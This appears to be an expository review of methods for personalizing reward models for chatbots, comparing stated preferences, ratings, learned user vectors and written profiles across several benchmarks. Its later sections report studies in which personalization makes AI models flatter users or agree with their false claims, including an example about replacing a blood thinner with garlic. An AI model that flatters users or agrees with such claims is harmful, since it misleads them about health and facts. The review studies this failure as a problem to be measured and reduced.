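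One argument for following Tomás's instruction is that his ratings don't account for the time he spends reading long answers all day at work. Scoring an answer in a study takes a few seconds and has no consequences, so he may have written the instruction to save time that the ratings ignore. A high score can also rest on a misleading cue. Longer answers seemed more factual to PRISM participants, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. If Tomás is rewarding the appearance of thoroughness, an assistant trained on his ratings will learn to produce that appearance.

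Flattery makes this argument stronger. In *PRISM-X*, fine-tuning on people's choices made the models more sycophantic, or more inclined to flatter and agree, by 0.5 points on a 10-point scale scored by a language model. Each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a conversation rating 2.25 points higher, after accounting for length. If Tomás had written "Don't flatter me" and then rated flattering answers higher, his ratings wouldn't show that his request was insincere. People make such requests because they know they respond to flattery and would rather not. Kirk and colleagues cite evidence that sycophantic AI makes people less inclined to help others, and they warn that training on immediate reactions may serve users badly over months or years. Their experiment didn't measure those longer-term effects.

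Kirk and colleagues asked participants how acceptable they found different methods of personalization. Methods that rely on what a user deliberately provides averaged 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences without asking. The first group includes stating preferences and rating answers, the two methods participants found most acceptable. The survey counts against inferring Tomás's tastes from his chat history or personality, but it gives no reason to prefer his instruction to his ratings.

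Whether to follow Tomás's instruction or his ratings depends on why they differ. If the instruction was vague, his ratings should clarify it. If his ratings reflect something he would rather resist, the instruction should take priority. If he wants different things in different situations, both may be accurate, but neither should be applied everywhere. The data can't always distinguish these cases, but asking him often could: "You asked for brief answers but tend to prefer longer ones. Should I add more detail?"

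Until he replies, a reasonable default is to treat the instruction as a limit and use his ratings to choose among the answers that meet it. Suppose three answers have 40, 90 and 300 words, and a model fitted to his ratings gives them scores of 0.2, 1.0 and 1.6. If "brief" means under 100 words, the default is the 90-word answer, rather than the longest, which scores highest, or the shortest, which a literal reading of the instruction would favour. This works for length, format and flattery, where one can check whether an answer complies, but much less well for a wish such as "be creative", because only Tomás's reactions can show which answers he finds creative.

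## Written descriptions compared with learned user vectors

For Tomás's ratings to guide his assistant, the system has to record what they show about his preferences. A language model can write a description, such as "rewards detail but wants answers under 100 words". The main alternative is a learned user vector, which represents his preferences as numbers instead of words. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* describes vectors as the dominant choice in recommender systems because they are efficient and rank items well, though they reveal little about what the system has learned. Researchers testing reward models that use written descriptions usually compare them with two vector methods, VPL and PAL.

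### How VPL and PAL represent a user

Variational preference learning (VPL) comes from *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), by Poddar, Wan and colleagues. It computes a vector from a handful of a person's labeled choices, each consisting of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Ryan and colleagues adapted it to chatbot conversations as follows:

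1. A frozen language model converts the preferred and rejected answers, each with its prompt, into embeddings.
2. A small network condenses each pair of embeddings, and an attention layer combines the results from all the pairs.
3. From this, the system computes a mean and a variance for the numbers in the user's vector z. In training it draws z at random from that distribution, and in testing it uses the mean.
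4. The reward model joins z to the embedding of a new prompt and answer, and another small network turns the combination into a score.

The training loss is the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty that grows as the distribution of z moves away from a standard normal distribution. If someone's choices provide little information, the penalty keeps their vector near zero, and the model treats them as a fairly typical user. VPL can serve a new user without retraining, but it needs some of their choices first. Ryan and colleagues tested it with 5, 10 and 15 choices.

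Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, describe each user as a mixture of prototypes, which are typical tastes that the model learns from everyone's choices. In the version they used most, the score of answer y to prompt x is

r(x, y | user) = w₁r₁(x, y) + … + w_K r_K(x, y),

where r_k is the score from prototype k, and the user's weights w₁ to w_K are never negative and add up to 1. (In the other version, each user has an ideal point, and an answer scores higher the closer it lies to that point.)

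Suppose one prototype scores brevity highly and gives the short Answer A to Ines's question 2 points and the full-page Answer B none. Another scores thoroughness highly and gives the reverse. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, Ines's scores are 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so the model predicts a 77% chance that she prefers A. With two prototypes, the model has to learn only one number about her, because the weights add up to 1. However, it cannot represent a taste that is stronger than the prototypes' or that no mixture of them can express.

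For a new user, PAL keeps the prototypes fixed and fits only the weights. It can also start with the average weights of existing users, which treats the new user as a generic one. Chen and colleagues tested PAL on summaries of Reddit posts, in a version of the data where most people prefer longer summaries and a minority prefer shorter ones. With ten comparisons from each new user, PAL was 91.6% accurate, compared with 92.8% for known users. The method of Li and colleagues, which gives each known user an ID, was 91.0% accurate for known users but 55.3% for new ones.

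That 36-point gap mostly reflects the benefit of having ten comparisons, because Li and colleagues' method uses only the part shared across users when a user is unknown. The preference in this test is also very simple, and a new user could have conveyed it by writing "I like short summaries".

| Representation | What a new user has to provide | What the system does with it |
|---|---|---|
| VPL vector | Several choices between two answers | Computes a vector, with no retraining |
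| PAL weights | A few choices, or none for an average user's weights | Fits the weights and leaves the prototypes alone |
| Stated description | A few sentences | Reads them with the prompt and answer |
| Inferred description | Past conversations or choices | Has a language model write a text, then reads it |

### How many choices a description is worth

Statistics sets an upper limit on how much a system can learn from a few choices. Suppose the only thing to learn about Ines is w, the weight she puts on brevity, and one answer in every comparison is exactly one unit briefer than the other. She picks the briefer answer with probability p = σ(w). In the Bradley–Terry model, one comparison carries p(1 − p) units of information about w, which is at most 1/4. After n comparisons the total is at most n/4, so the standard error of an unbiased estimate of w is at least

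1/√(n/4) = 2/√n.

The standard error of a user's estimated weight on brevity is about 0.9 after five comparisons and 0.2 after a hundred. If her true weight is 1, she picks the briefer answer 73% of the time and has about a one in eight chance of picking the longer answer in at least three of the first five comparisons. A system that relied on those five alone would then rank longer answers above briefer ones for her.

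A true description, such as "I prefer short answers", prevents this mistake before she has compared anything. It doesn't specify how strong the preference is, so the reward model has to guess her weight from what it learned about other people who wrote similar things. Suppose the typical error of that guess is 0.5. An estimate from her choices needs at least 16 comparisons to do as well, since 2/√16 = 0.5. Further comparisons can reduce its error, while the error from the description stays at 0.5. If the description is false and the resulting guess is off by 1.5, two comparisons could be enough to beat it.

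Real comparisons are usually less informative than this. If the answers differ by only half a unit, the limit doubles to 4/√n, and matching the description takes 64 comparisons instead of 16. PRISM's short answers often differ little in length. A person's taste also has more than one dimension, and without other people's data, finding a single best fit for ten weights takes at least ten comparisons.

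VPL and PAL can do better than the formula for most people because they don't rely only on one person's choices. They start from other users' preferences and move away from them as the person makes more choices. This helps less for someone with unusual taste.

The median user has seven choices on Chatbot Arena and 22 pairs on PRISM. The standard errors are at least 0.76 and 0.43, respectively, even if the system keeps no choices for testing. Existing datasets should therefore favour good descriptions over vectors.

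### Results on PersonalRewardBench

Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench by filtering Chatbot Arena and PRISM for choices where personal taste might matter. They kept users with at least five pairs, then had GPT-4o mini remove questions and answers that reasonable people wouldn't disagree about, such as sums and translations. This filter was right on 83% of the examples they had labeled by hand. Five language models then judged every remaining pair, and the researchers dropped the pairs on which all five agreed.

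Users in the Chatbot Arena subset asked whatever they liked. Only 131 of them remained after filtering, and 89 of those are in the test set. The PRISM subset has more than 700 participants and over ten times as many pairs, but many of these pairs come from the same few conversations about values or controversial subjects.

The table gives the accuracy of models with 8 billion parameters, as measured by Zhang and colleagues.

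| Model | Information about the user | Chatbot Arena (%) | PRISM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | None | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| VPL | Vector from past choices | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| PAL | Weights on prototypes | 57.3 | 56.7 |
| SynthesizeMe reward model | Persona and selected past choices | 69.8 | 62.8 |
| P-GenRM | Persona and rubric inferred from past choices | 72.7 | 65.3 |

SynthesizeMe and P-GenRM infer their descriptions from users' past choices, and none of the methods in this comparison uses a description the user wrote. The benchmark therefore tests whether past choices are more useful when represented as text or as numbers. It doesn't test the main advantage of a user-written description, which is that it works before the user has made any choices.

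The pooled model beat both vector methods by between 5 and 10 points, although it had no information about individuals. This may be mostly because it had more training data. Ryan and colleagues mark only the pooled and SynthesizeMe reward models as trained on the unfiltered data, which contains 23,025 training examples from Chatbot Arena and 43,532 from PRISM. The filtered data has only 23 training users for Chatbot Arena and 280 for PRISM, so VPL may have had to learn what vectors mean from as few as 23 people.

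The vector methods are better compared with a language model that reads SynthesizeMe's descriptions without any such training. Llama 3.1 8B, used this way, scored 61.1% on Chatbot Arena, 3 points above VPL, and 54.7% on PRISM, 3.6 points below VPL, which had more people to learn from there. The Chatbot Arena difference is within the margin of error, but the pattern is what one would expect if vectors need a large population to be useful.

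The effect of SynthesizeMe's descriptions is easier to isolate, because its reward model and the pooled model train on the same choices. The descriptions added 2.6 points on Chatbot Arena and subtracted 0.4 on PRISM. In Ryan and colleagues' own run, they added 1.4 and subtracted 1.6. All of these differences could be due to chance. Ryan and colleagues recommend their method mainly for language models that haven't been fine-tuned.

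P-GenRM has the strongest result for written descriptions. It beat the pooled model by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.0 on PRISM, each about two standard errors. But P-GenRM was also trained on o3's reasoning and with reinforcement learning, and Zhang and colleagues didn't train a version without information about the user, so the gains can't be attributed entirely to the descriptions. With only one past choice to work from, P-GenRM scored 59.8% on Chatbot Arena, well below the pooled model.

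When every cluster of PRISM participants counts equally, accuracy falls from 63.4% to 60.6% for the pooled model with 70 billion parameters and from 63.7% to 61.5% for the SynthesizeMe reward model of the same size, while P-GenRM's accuracy barely changes. This suggests that the pooled model is less accurate for people with less common tastes, as expected when the majority's preferences outweigh theirs in the pooled data, and that a good description can help with those tastes. However, the clusters came from P-GenRM's own analyses, which may have favoured it.

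The low scores for PAL and VPL may also partly reflect how the methods were adapted. Ryan and colleagues gave PAL only two prototypes, so it models everyone in PRISM as a mix of the same two. In their run, PAL beat VPL by about 2 points on Chatbot Arena, while in Zhang and colleagues' run VPL was slightly ahead.

### Results on Personalized RewardBench

Personalized RewardBench, a benchmark by Ma and colleagues, contains 2,830 pairs of answers in which one meets the asker's criteria and the other avoids them. Each question comes with a profile of up to ten of the asker's earlier questions and explanations, which a search model selected for relevance. When annotators criticized an answer, the researchers regenerated it with the criticism in the prompt, for 156 pairs in the first round and 26 in the second.

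When answers are generated to order, the two groups may differ in style. A simple classifier given only how often each answer used function words such as "the" and "of" was right 61% to 65% of the time, so there is some difference. Reward models don't seem to rely on it, because their accuracy changed by at most about 2 points when another model reworded every answer.

Ma and colleagues fine-tuned several kinds of reward model on Chatbot Arena choices, then tested them here with and without the asker's profile. The table gives percent accuracy for models based on Llama 3.1 8B, first without the profile and then with it.

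| Model | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle and personal development | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 59.3 / 60.7 | 57.5 / 60.3 | 60.9 / 62.4 |
| VPL | 58.3 / 62.7 | 67.3 / 70.5 | 67.0 / 66.7 |
| PAL | 48.8 / 52.0 | 49.3 / 56.7 | 51.5 / 57.3 |
| SynthesizeMe | 60.0 / 59.7 | 58.3 / 58.7 | 62.4 / 61.3 |

In the main results, which don't use the profile, VPL beats SynthesizeMe in two of the three subject areas, by 9 points in lifestyle and almost 5 in society. With the profile, VPL wins in all three. The models tested under these names differ from the original ones, so the results don't necessarily show that learned vectors work better than written descriptions.

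VPL normally computes its vector from a user's labeled choices. Ma and colleagues had no such choices because each user had only one question, so they put the profile into the prompt as text and used a frozen language model to convert the prompt and answer into numbers. SynthesizeMe normally tests explanations against a user's choices and gives the reward model a persona and examples as text. In their version, a language model summarized the user's past questions, and the reward model received the summary as an embedding rather than as text.

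The researchers also changed PAL. It couldn't fit weights to a new user's choices, so they trained a network to predict the weights from the text of the user's five most recent posts.

VPL's lead also depends on the underlying language model. With the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, SynthesizeMe beat VPL in all three areas, by 13 to 16 points without profiles and by 10 to 12 points with them. With both model sizes, SynthesizeMe's accuracy without profiles was within about 1.5 points of the ordinary reward model's. SynthesizeMe probably lost to VPL with the larger model because it shares the ordinary model's design, which did badly there for reasons unrelated to descriptions. Ma and colleagues don't explain VPL's lead, and these figures are not evidence that it comes from a better representation of users.

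### Raw history and inferred rubrics

On the same benchmark, existing reward models became less accurate when Ma and colleagues added a user's raw profile to the input, because the models had not been trained to infer anything about a new question from the user's ten earlier ones.

Ma and colleagues then trained a separate model, called a planner, to turn the profile and the new question into a rubric. LaMP-QA, the source of the questions, has 7,000 to 10,000 training questions in each subject area, all with criteria drawn from the asker's account. The planner learned to write such criteria word by word. The reward models generally regained the lost accuracy when given the planner's rubric instead of the raw profile, and they often did better than with no information about the user.

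Suppose Ines's history contains questions about moving her father's bed downstairs and arranging a physiotherapist. If these questions are pasted into a reward model's input, the model might score an answer higher for mentioning beds. A planner could infer from them that she wants practical steps that keep her father independent, which would help the reward model choose between Answers A and B.

The planner's rubrics are still far from the true ones. Given the user's real criteria, Gemini 3 Flash identified the intended answer 98% to 99% of the time, compared with 72% to 76% with no information about the user. The test is favourable because Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the answers, but the results suggest that a capable model can easily apply a precise description and that most of the difficulty is in getting one.

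### Whether benchmark scores predict better answers

Ma and colleagues also tested whether accuracy on a benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is. They used each of six scalar reward models to choose the best of 16 answers from a small language model, and also as the reward for training that language model. Another model then judged the resulting answers by the asker's criteria.

The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on Personalized RewardBench and the quality of the answers was 0.26 when the model was used to choose the best of 16 answers and 0.37 when it was used for training. The correlations for the two subsets of PersonalRewardBench were between 0.03 and 0.14. Based on these results and on measures that give more weight to the top of the ranking, Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark, Personalized RewardBench, faithfully predicts how a reward model will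 steer a language model.

Six models are too few to support that conclusion, and neither correlation is near 0.89, the threshold for statistical significance when ranking six items. The benchmark did rank the best reward model first, but the one it ranked last, a small InternLM model, produced the second-best answers in both tests. The researchers' confidence intervals show that they measured each model's accuracy precisely, but that precision doesn't make up for having only six models.

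The training results are also unusual because Ma and colleagues removed the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training with two of the six reward models made the language model worse on average. The benchmark's standard setup gives reward models no information about the user, so the experiment compares general reward models. It does not test whether using a description well leads to better answers for the person described.

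### Why text might generalize to unseen users

The usual argument for written descriptions is that words mean the same thing when they come from a user who wasn't in the training data. This helps a reward model only if words can express that user's preferences, the description is accurate, and the model has learned to interpret the description instead of matching the user to a type from its training data.

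Some tastes meet the first condition easily. For example, "I like short summaries" captures everything that separates the two groups in the Reddit test. Other tastes may not meet it. Ryan and colleagues tested several versions of SynthesizeMe on language models without fine-tuning, and in five of six settings the best version, or one tied for best, included some of the user's past choices as examples. A vector has an advantage for such tastes because it can represent a pattern that nobody has a name for. Chen and colleagues use PAL for choices between generated images as well as texts, and few people could write down exactly what they like in a picture.

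The accuracy of a written description is harder to guarantee than that of a learned vector, because a user can sincerely write that she wants brief responses and still choose longer ones. A vector fitted to her choices can be wrong by chance, but collecting more choices reduces that error, while an inaccurate description stays inaccurate until someone revises it.

Unusual descriptions can show whether a reward model uses the whole meaning of a description or only matches it to a known type of user. Suppose a model has learned from many users that the word "concise" goes with a liking for short answers. A new user writes, "I used to want concise answers, but now I want to see every step." A model that only matches descriptions to types might group her with the users who like brevity, while one that uses the whole description would favour the longer answer. Both could score equally well on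 a test set of ordinary descriptions.

There is good evidence that reward models can interpret simple statements. In Nam and colleagues' pet experiment, descriptions still worked for users who preferred animals absent from training, while VPL's vectors did no better than chance. Models trained to follow written principles also handle new ones. But most descriptions of people don't state what to reward, as "prefers rabbits" and "use clear language" do.

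The evidence is weaker for real people. In Nam and colleagues' test, neither descriptions nor VPL beat the pooled model on unseen PRISM participants. In Ma and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, adding the profile improved accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons for 8-billion-parameter models but in only 5 of 15 for 3-billion-parameter models. If fine-tuning had taught the models a general ability to use profiles, the benefit should depend less on the starting model.

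PersonalRewardBench doesn't settle the question either, because its test users were not strictly unseen. Ryan and colleagues trained the pooled and SynthesizeMe reward models on everything except those users' last choices, so the training data included their earlier ones.

A stricter test would leave a whole kind of preference out of training, as well as particular people. A researcher could train a reward model only on people whose descriptions don't mention humour, then test it on people who ask for jokes and people who hate them. Tang and colleagues did something similar when they left out one axis of disagreement at a time. Researchers could also reword a description without changing its meaning, and reverse its meaning with as few changes as possible. Both would help to show whether the model uses what a description means or only matches its wording to descriptions from training.

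Matching users to known types isn't always a serious fault. On one dataset of toxicity ratings, Sorensen and colleagues found that eight shared profiles captured most of the usable information about individuals. When people fall into so few types, a reward model needs to do little more than assign a newcomer to the right one. PAL does this explicitly with its prototypes. Matching works badly for people whose combination of tastes wasn't in the training data, and reading their descriptions would help them most.

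### Methods that combine text and vectors

A description and a record of choices can also be combined. In the earlier example, a description that predicts Ines's weight with an error of 0.5 carries as much information as 16 ideal comparisons. If its error is independent of the noise in her choices, the information adds up. After 16 comparisons, the combined error is about 0.35, compared with 0.5 from either source alone. After 100 comparisons, adding the description only reduces the error from 0.20 to 0.19. The natural design is to start with an estimate from the description and gradually correct it using her choices.

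Ma and colleagues' version of PAL implements the first half of this design by predicting a new user's weights from text. With the profile, it scored only 51% to 57% across both model sizes. However, it was trained on summaries of Chatbot Arena users' questions and tested with posts from a different website.

P-GenRM, which finds similar users through embeddings of its written analyses, is a more successful hybrid. With eight rubrics for the user alone, it was 73.6% accurate on Chatbot Arena and 65.8% on PRISM. Adding four similar users raised this to 74.3% and 67.5%. Most of the accuracy comes from the text, while the vectors help to find similar users. Zhang and colleagues tried between 25 and 125 clusters, and accuracy peaked at 50 on both datasets, but the differences were small.

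*Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* presents BLUE, a system that uses vectors to teach a language model to write better profiles. A model with 1 billion parameters reads someone's purchases or reviews and writes several candidate profiles. A frozen embedding model turns each profile into a vector, once on its own and once together with the ten most recent interactions. BLUE gives a profile a higher reward if these vectors are close to the vector of the next item the person chose and far from those of other items. To keep the text usable on its own, BLUE also rewards a profile if the language model can pick the next item from a list after reading it.

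BLUE was trained on people who reviewed clothing on Amazon and tested on reviewers of books, electronics, sports goods and local businesses. The task was to rank each person's next item above 99 others. BLUE consistently outperformed the other methods tested, including when the embedding model was also trained. This is encouraging evidence that a profile based on one subject can help predict a person's preferences in another, but choosing a product is a different task from preferring one chatbot answer to another.

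*From Correctness to Preference* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a hybrid reward model to train agents, language models that carry out tasks in several steps with outside tools. If two users ask for a day trip in Tokyo, for example, one may want museums and the other anime shops. The reward model first converts several texts about the user into vectors and merges them, which is meant to help with users who have little history. It then adds information from a network that links users to the items they have interacted with.

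People sometimes choose things only because they are popular, so the model has one component for personal interest and another for conformity. Training gives unpopular items more weight in the first component and popular items more weight in the second. The system multiplies the user's vector by a vector for the agent's action to get a preference score, then combines that score with a language model's evaluation. The researchers report that agents trained with the full system were better personalized than those trained with rival methods. They acknowledge that having two components doesn't guarantee that the model has separated personal interest from conformity.

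## Reading, correcting and misusing a description

Ines can read "Prefers short answers that start with advice" and delete it if it's wrong, which she couldn't do with a vector of 512 numbers. Nam et al. and Sorensen et al. both count this as an advantage of text and suggest letting users edit their profiles, but neither group tested editing with users. Editing is worthwhile only if Ines understands the text, the reward model's scores reflect her reading of it, and her edits change those scores as she intended.

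### Whether users recognize themselves

Most descriptions are easy to read, but some are too vague to be right or wrong. *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks rewritten profiles by having a language model split them into single claims and label each one as supported by the original profile, contradicted by it, absent from it, or too vague to check. This can catch claims that a rewrite invented, but only the user can say whether the original profile was right.

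Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) put the question in their title, *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, to 18 regular ChatGPT users. Their tool drew inferences from each participant's chat history and linked each inference to the messages it came from. Participants rated 215 inferences, of which they chose about half and the tool picked the rest for their sensitivity. They judged 77.2% to be accurate, though this selection may not represent everything a model would infer. Some errors came from misreading the source. The tool treated a job advertisement that one participant had pasted in as facts about that person. It also turned another participant's single request into a habit, and she wanted to reply that she had asked only once.

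In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people in their twenties chat with a bot over several weeks. A language model then used the chats to fill in a 57-question values survey on each person's behalf. In a blind comparison, 15 participants preferred the chart from their own survey answers and five preferred the model's. The model tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. Participants also objected when it read too much into things they had happened to mention. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026), which discusses the same experiment, reports that people cared about the strength of a view as well as its content. A profile that names the right value can therefore still misrepresent how strongly someone holds it.

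These studies show that people find mistakes and want to correct them. Neither study passed the corrections to a reward model, so they don't show whether a corrected profile leads to better scores.

A correction also has to last. SynthesizeMe puts past choices next to the persona, and P-GenRM writes a new persona for each question. If Ines deletes "prefers short answers" but the choices that led to it remain, either system could act on the same inference again. The system should store her correction separately and give it priority over anything it infers later.

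### The edit test

The most direct way to find out whether a description drives the score is to keep the prompt and both answers fixed, change one sentence of the description, and score the answers again. Let z be the original description and z′ the edited one. The effect of the edit on Answer A's lead over Answer B is

[r(x, A | z′) − r(x, B | z′)] − [r(x, A | z) − r(x, B | z)].

For Ines's question about her father's driving, a developer might try these edits:

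| Original text | Edited text | What should happen to A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| "Start with the answer" | "Show me the full reasoning first" | It should fall, probably below zero |
| "Start with the answer" | "Get to the point at once" | It should barely change |
| "I teach chemistry" | "I teach history" | It should stay the same |
| "Woman, 52" | "Man, 52" | It should stay the same |

Suppose A leads by 1.2 points, which gives a 77% chance that Ines prefers it. If asking for the full reasoning changes the lead to −0.9, the chance falls to 29% and the ranking reverses, as it should. If changing her subject to history lowers the lead to 0.3, A still ranks first, but the chance falls to 57%, though her subject should not matter. The test should therefore record the size of the change as well as the ranking.

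The test also needs both edits that should change the reward model's scores and edits that should not, because a model that ignores descriptions fails only on the first kind. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites similar requirements for models prompted with personas: irrelevant attributes should leave performance unchanged, and relevant ones should affect it consistently.

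If the description says twice that Ines likes brevity, deleting one mention may not change the score even though the model uses the information. Generative reward models can give different scores on repeated runs, so an edit has to change the score by more than that variation to count as evidence. Someone also has to decide how the edit should affect the scores before seeing them, preferably people whom the edited sentence accurately describes.

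A complementary test is to edit the answers. *RewardExplainer* (2026) adds a named behaviour to the lower-scoring answer or removes it from the higher-scoring one, then checks whether the score changes as expected. If Ines's description makes the reward model favour brevity, shortening Answer B should raise its score.

### How closely predictions follow the text

Sorensen and colleagues ran a coarser version of the edit test, swapping whole profiles instead of single sentences. For each item, their decoder predicted ratings with 100 profiles, and they kept the two whose predictions differed most. They then gave Gemini both profiles and both predictions and asked it to match them. In one example, the item is choosing not to get a vaccine. One profile puts the collective good first, and the other puts individual liberty first. One prediction is a 92% chance of "moral", and the other is a 94%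 chance of "immoral".

Gemini matched them correctly 90% to 96% of the time on five datasets and 80% on PRISM, where guessing would give 50%. So the decoder's predictions usually change in the direction that the profile's plain meaning suggests. But the test used the most divergent pairs out of 100 profiles, and the effect of editing one sentence could be much harder to predict. The observer was also the model that had written the profiles, not a person. The test didn't check whether predictions stay the same after an irrelevant change.

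Sorensen and colleagues also tested calibration. A decoder is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the ratings it gives a 70% chance turn out to be right. The profile decoders were close to this, which the researchers attribute partly to training for only one pass through the data. Decoders given other information about the raters did similarly well, so good calibration isn't specific to text. It also doesn't show that a decoder uses the description, because if 70% of people prefer short answers, a model that predicts 70% for everyone is perfectly calibrated.

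Ines can use calibration to judge how far to trust a prediction, at least for profiles like those in the tests, but it is less informative about particular items. When Sorensen and colleagues used 100 profiles as a simulated population, the predicted agreement between raters explained less than 20% of the variation in actual agreement, partly because only about five people had rated each item.

The closest test on reward models edits users' histories instead of written descriptions. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took models that read a user's past choices and swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in that history. The swapped history describes someone with opposite tastes, yet on average only 14.05% of the models' initially correct predictions changed. The models did use the history, since including it raised training accuracy from 48% to 97% on one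 dataset. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as the subjects of past questions, and missed which answer the user had preferred.

A written description might avoid this problem because it states the direction of a preference outright. The model from Pitis and colleagues usually reversed its ranking when a one-sentence criterion was reversed. It is an open question whether a reward model does the same when one line changes in a paragraph about a person.

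Wang and colleagues' own remedy moves away from text. For each past choice, their method updates some of the model's weights W:

W ← W + ηv(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ.

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers, v is a direction associated with high reward, and η sets the size of the step. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the update, so the update always preserves which answer was preferred. The method outperformed the methods it was compared with by up to 5.85 percentage points, but it stores Ines's tastes in weights that she can't read.

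Irrelevant text can also have too much influence. In an example from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), a user who likes a lively home full of people asks for help with a moody cat. The stored preference made words such as "reunion" and "lively" much more likely to appear in the answer, where they would otherwise have had almost no chance of appearing. The experiment tested a model that writes answers, but a reward model with the same fault would favour an answer that mentions parties.

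### Demographic details that trigger stereotypes

Suppose Ines's description begins "Woman, 52", and a reward model has learned that women her age like reassurance. It might score the blunt Answer A lower even though she asked for no pep talks. If changing "woman" to "man" puts Answer A back in the lead, the model gives more weight to an assumption about a group than to what she wrote. This can happen even if the personas used to train it contained no caricatures, because a language model keeps associations from its earlier training.

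*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) used test cases about airports to compare how much different details shift the preferences that a language model generates. It measured the shifts with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The shift was 0.13 for adding a persona, 0.33 for age and 0.26 for education. Large shifts are a reason to test these details separately, but they aren't necessarily stereotypes, because people of different ages may want different things.

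In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), Harry, Ngong and colleagues gave reward models identical answers with different psychological profiles of the user. One model favoured a vulnerable user the most, while another penalized the same user the most. The researchers warn that developers could accidentally train assistants to serve such users better or worse. This can happen only if the profile changes the gap between the rewards for different answers, or if the training algorithm compares rewards across users.

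The simplest remedy is to leave demographic facts out unless they improve predictions for the kind of question at hand, which they rarely do outside politics. Where a developer keeps them, training can include pairs of descriptions that differ only in an irrelevant detail, with the penalty

λ[Δ(z) − Δ(z′)]²,

where Δ is the gap between two answers' scores and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If changing "woman" to "man" moves the gap from 0.2 to 1.2, the penalty is λ. This discourages the model from using the detail directly, but other details, such as a name or a women's choir, can still reveal it. The penalty also shouldn't apply where the detail matters, as age may for a question about medication.

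### Sensitive facts in plain words

Ines might ask about carers' benefits, part-time contracts and selling a car. A summarizer could combine these questions into "Under financial strain; may leave teaching", which she never said. A vector could encode the same information, but anyone who opens a file of written descriptions can read it there.

Such an inference can be accurate and still unwelcome. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study judged 166 inferences accurate but considered 23 of them not useful for the system to know. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no need for it to remember family matters. Another felt that an accurate inference about legal records and gender identity was "a little bit of a violation". Some participants wanted to limit who could use an inference rather than correct it. Participants' average comfort was 3.75 out of 5 when the AI platform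 used the inferences, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on a user's behalf. The study may well understate how much people in general would object, because its 18 participants were all willing to let a tool analyse their chats.

A reward model often needs only a user's preference, without the reason for it. For example, "Wants practical steps" can help to rank answers to a user's questions about her father without recording that he had a stroke. Nam and colleagues recommend removing sensitive information before training. Sorensen and colleagues suggest giving groups of similar people a shared profile, or interviewing users so that they can choose what to reveal. Shared profiles worked about as well as individual ones on two of their datasets, so the extra privacy needn't always reduce accuracy. A system should also ask separately before using a description for advertising,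 since someone who accepts its use for better answers may not accept its use for advertising.

### Descriptions that have gone out of date

If Ines's father recovers, the description "Cares for her father and has little time" will be out of date but still sound plausible. A reward model using it could keep favouring short, practical answers after she has time for longer ones. General instructions may last better, as most of those in *PRISM-X* did.

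What people want can also vary from one situation to the next. For each of 1,667 Reddit users, Harry and colleagues scored three posts from different forums on 26 psychological traits. About 74% of the variance was between posts by the same person and 26% between people. That would mean a fixed description misses most of what matters at a given moment, but the 74% includes measurement error. The two methods for extracting traits had an average correlation of only 0.06 when they measured the same trait. Harry and colleagues argue that the results are too consistent across traits to be noise, but such weak agreement makes it hard to trust the exact split.

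Systems may struggle to notice that a preference has changed, because people seldom announce it. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test set about preferences that change over time, makes this deliberately difficult by having its simulated users reveal preferences only in passing remarks and never request a format or style.

One remedy is to date every statement and let those about circumstances expire sooner than those about taste. The system can also ask the user, as with Tomás's request for brevity. Checking a new profile against the old one isn't enough because a correct update would look like a contradiction.

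### Telling users what they already believe

Suppose Ines's profile says that she trusts herbal remedies, and she asks whether her father can replace his blood thinner with garlic capsules. A reward model trained to match the profile might give a higher score to an answer that says yes. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test set for excessive personalization, checks whether an assistant agrees with false claims like this one, always takes the user's side in moral disputes, or confirms invented memories.

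In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how often 14 models agreed with users they should have challenged. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages for invented people, each making a doubtful or false claim. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 to 21.4 points. A profile of someone else made little difference. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links user profiles to more agreement, though not in every model it tested.

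Those experiments tested models that write answers, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues also showed how a reward can cause the problem. They had Claude Opus write scoring rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained on these rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for rubrics that favoured the opposite values and 37.9% for a neutral judge. The researchers chose the 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage agreement, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. A rubric inferred from "Ines values family harmony" could contain the same incentive, and she might approve the description without seeing the rubric.

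Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest summarizing profiles differently, or withholding them when a question calls for correction. Withholding a profile would remove its influence, but the system would have to detect such questions and would lose useful information about tone. It could instead withhold only part of the profile, leaving out "trusts herbal remedies" but keeping "no pep talks".

### What a description should not change

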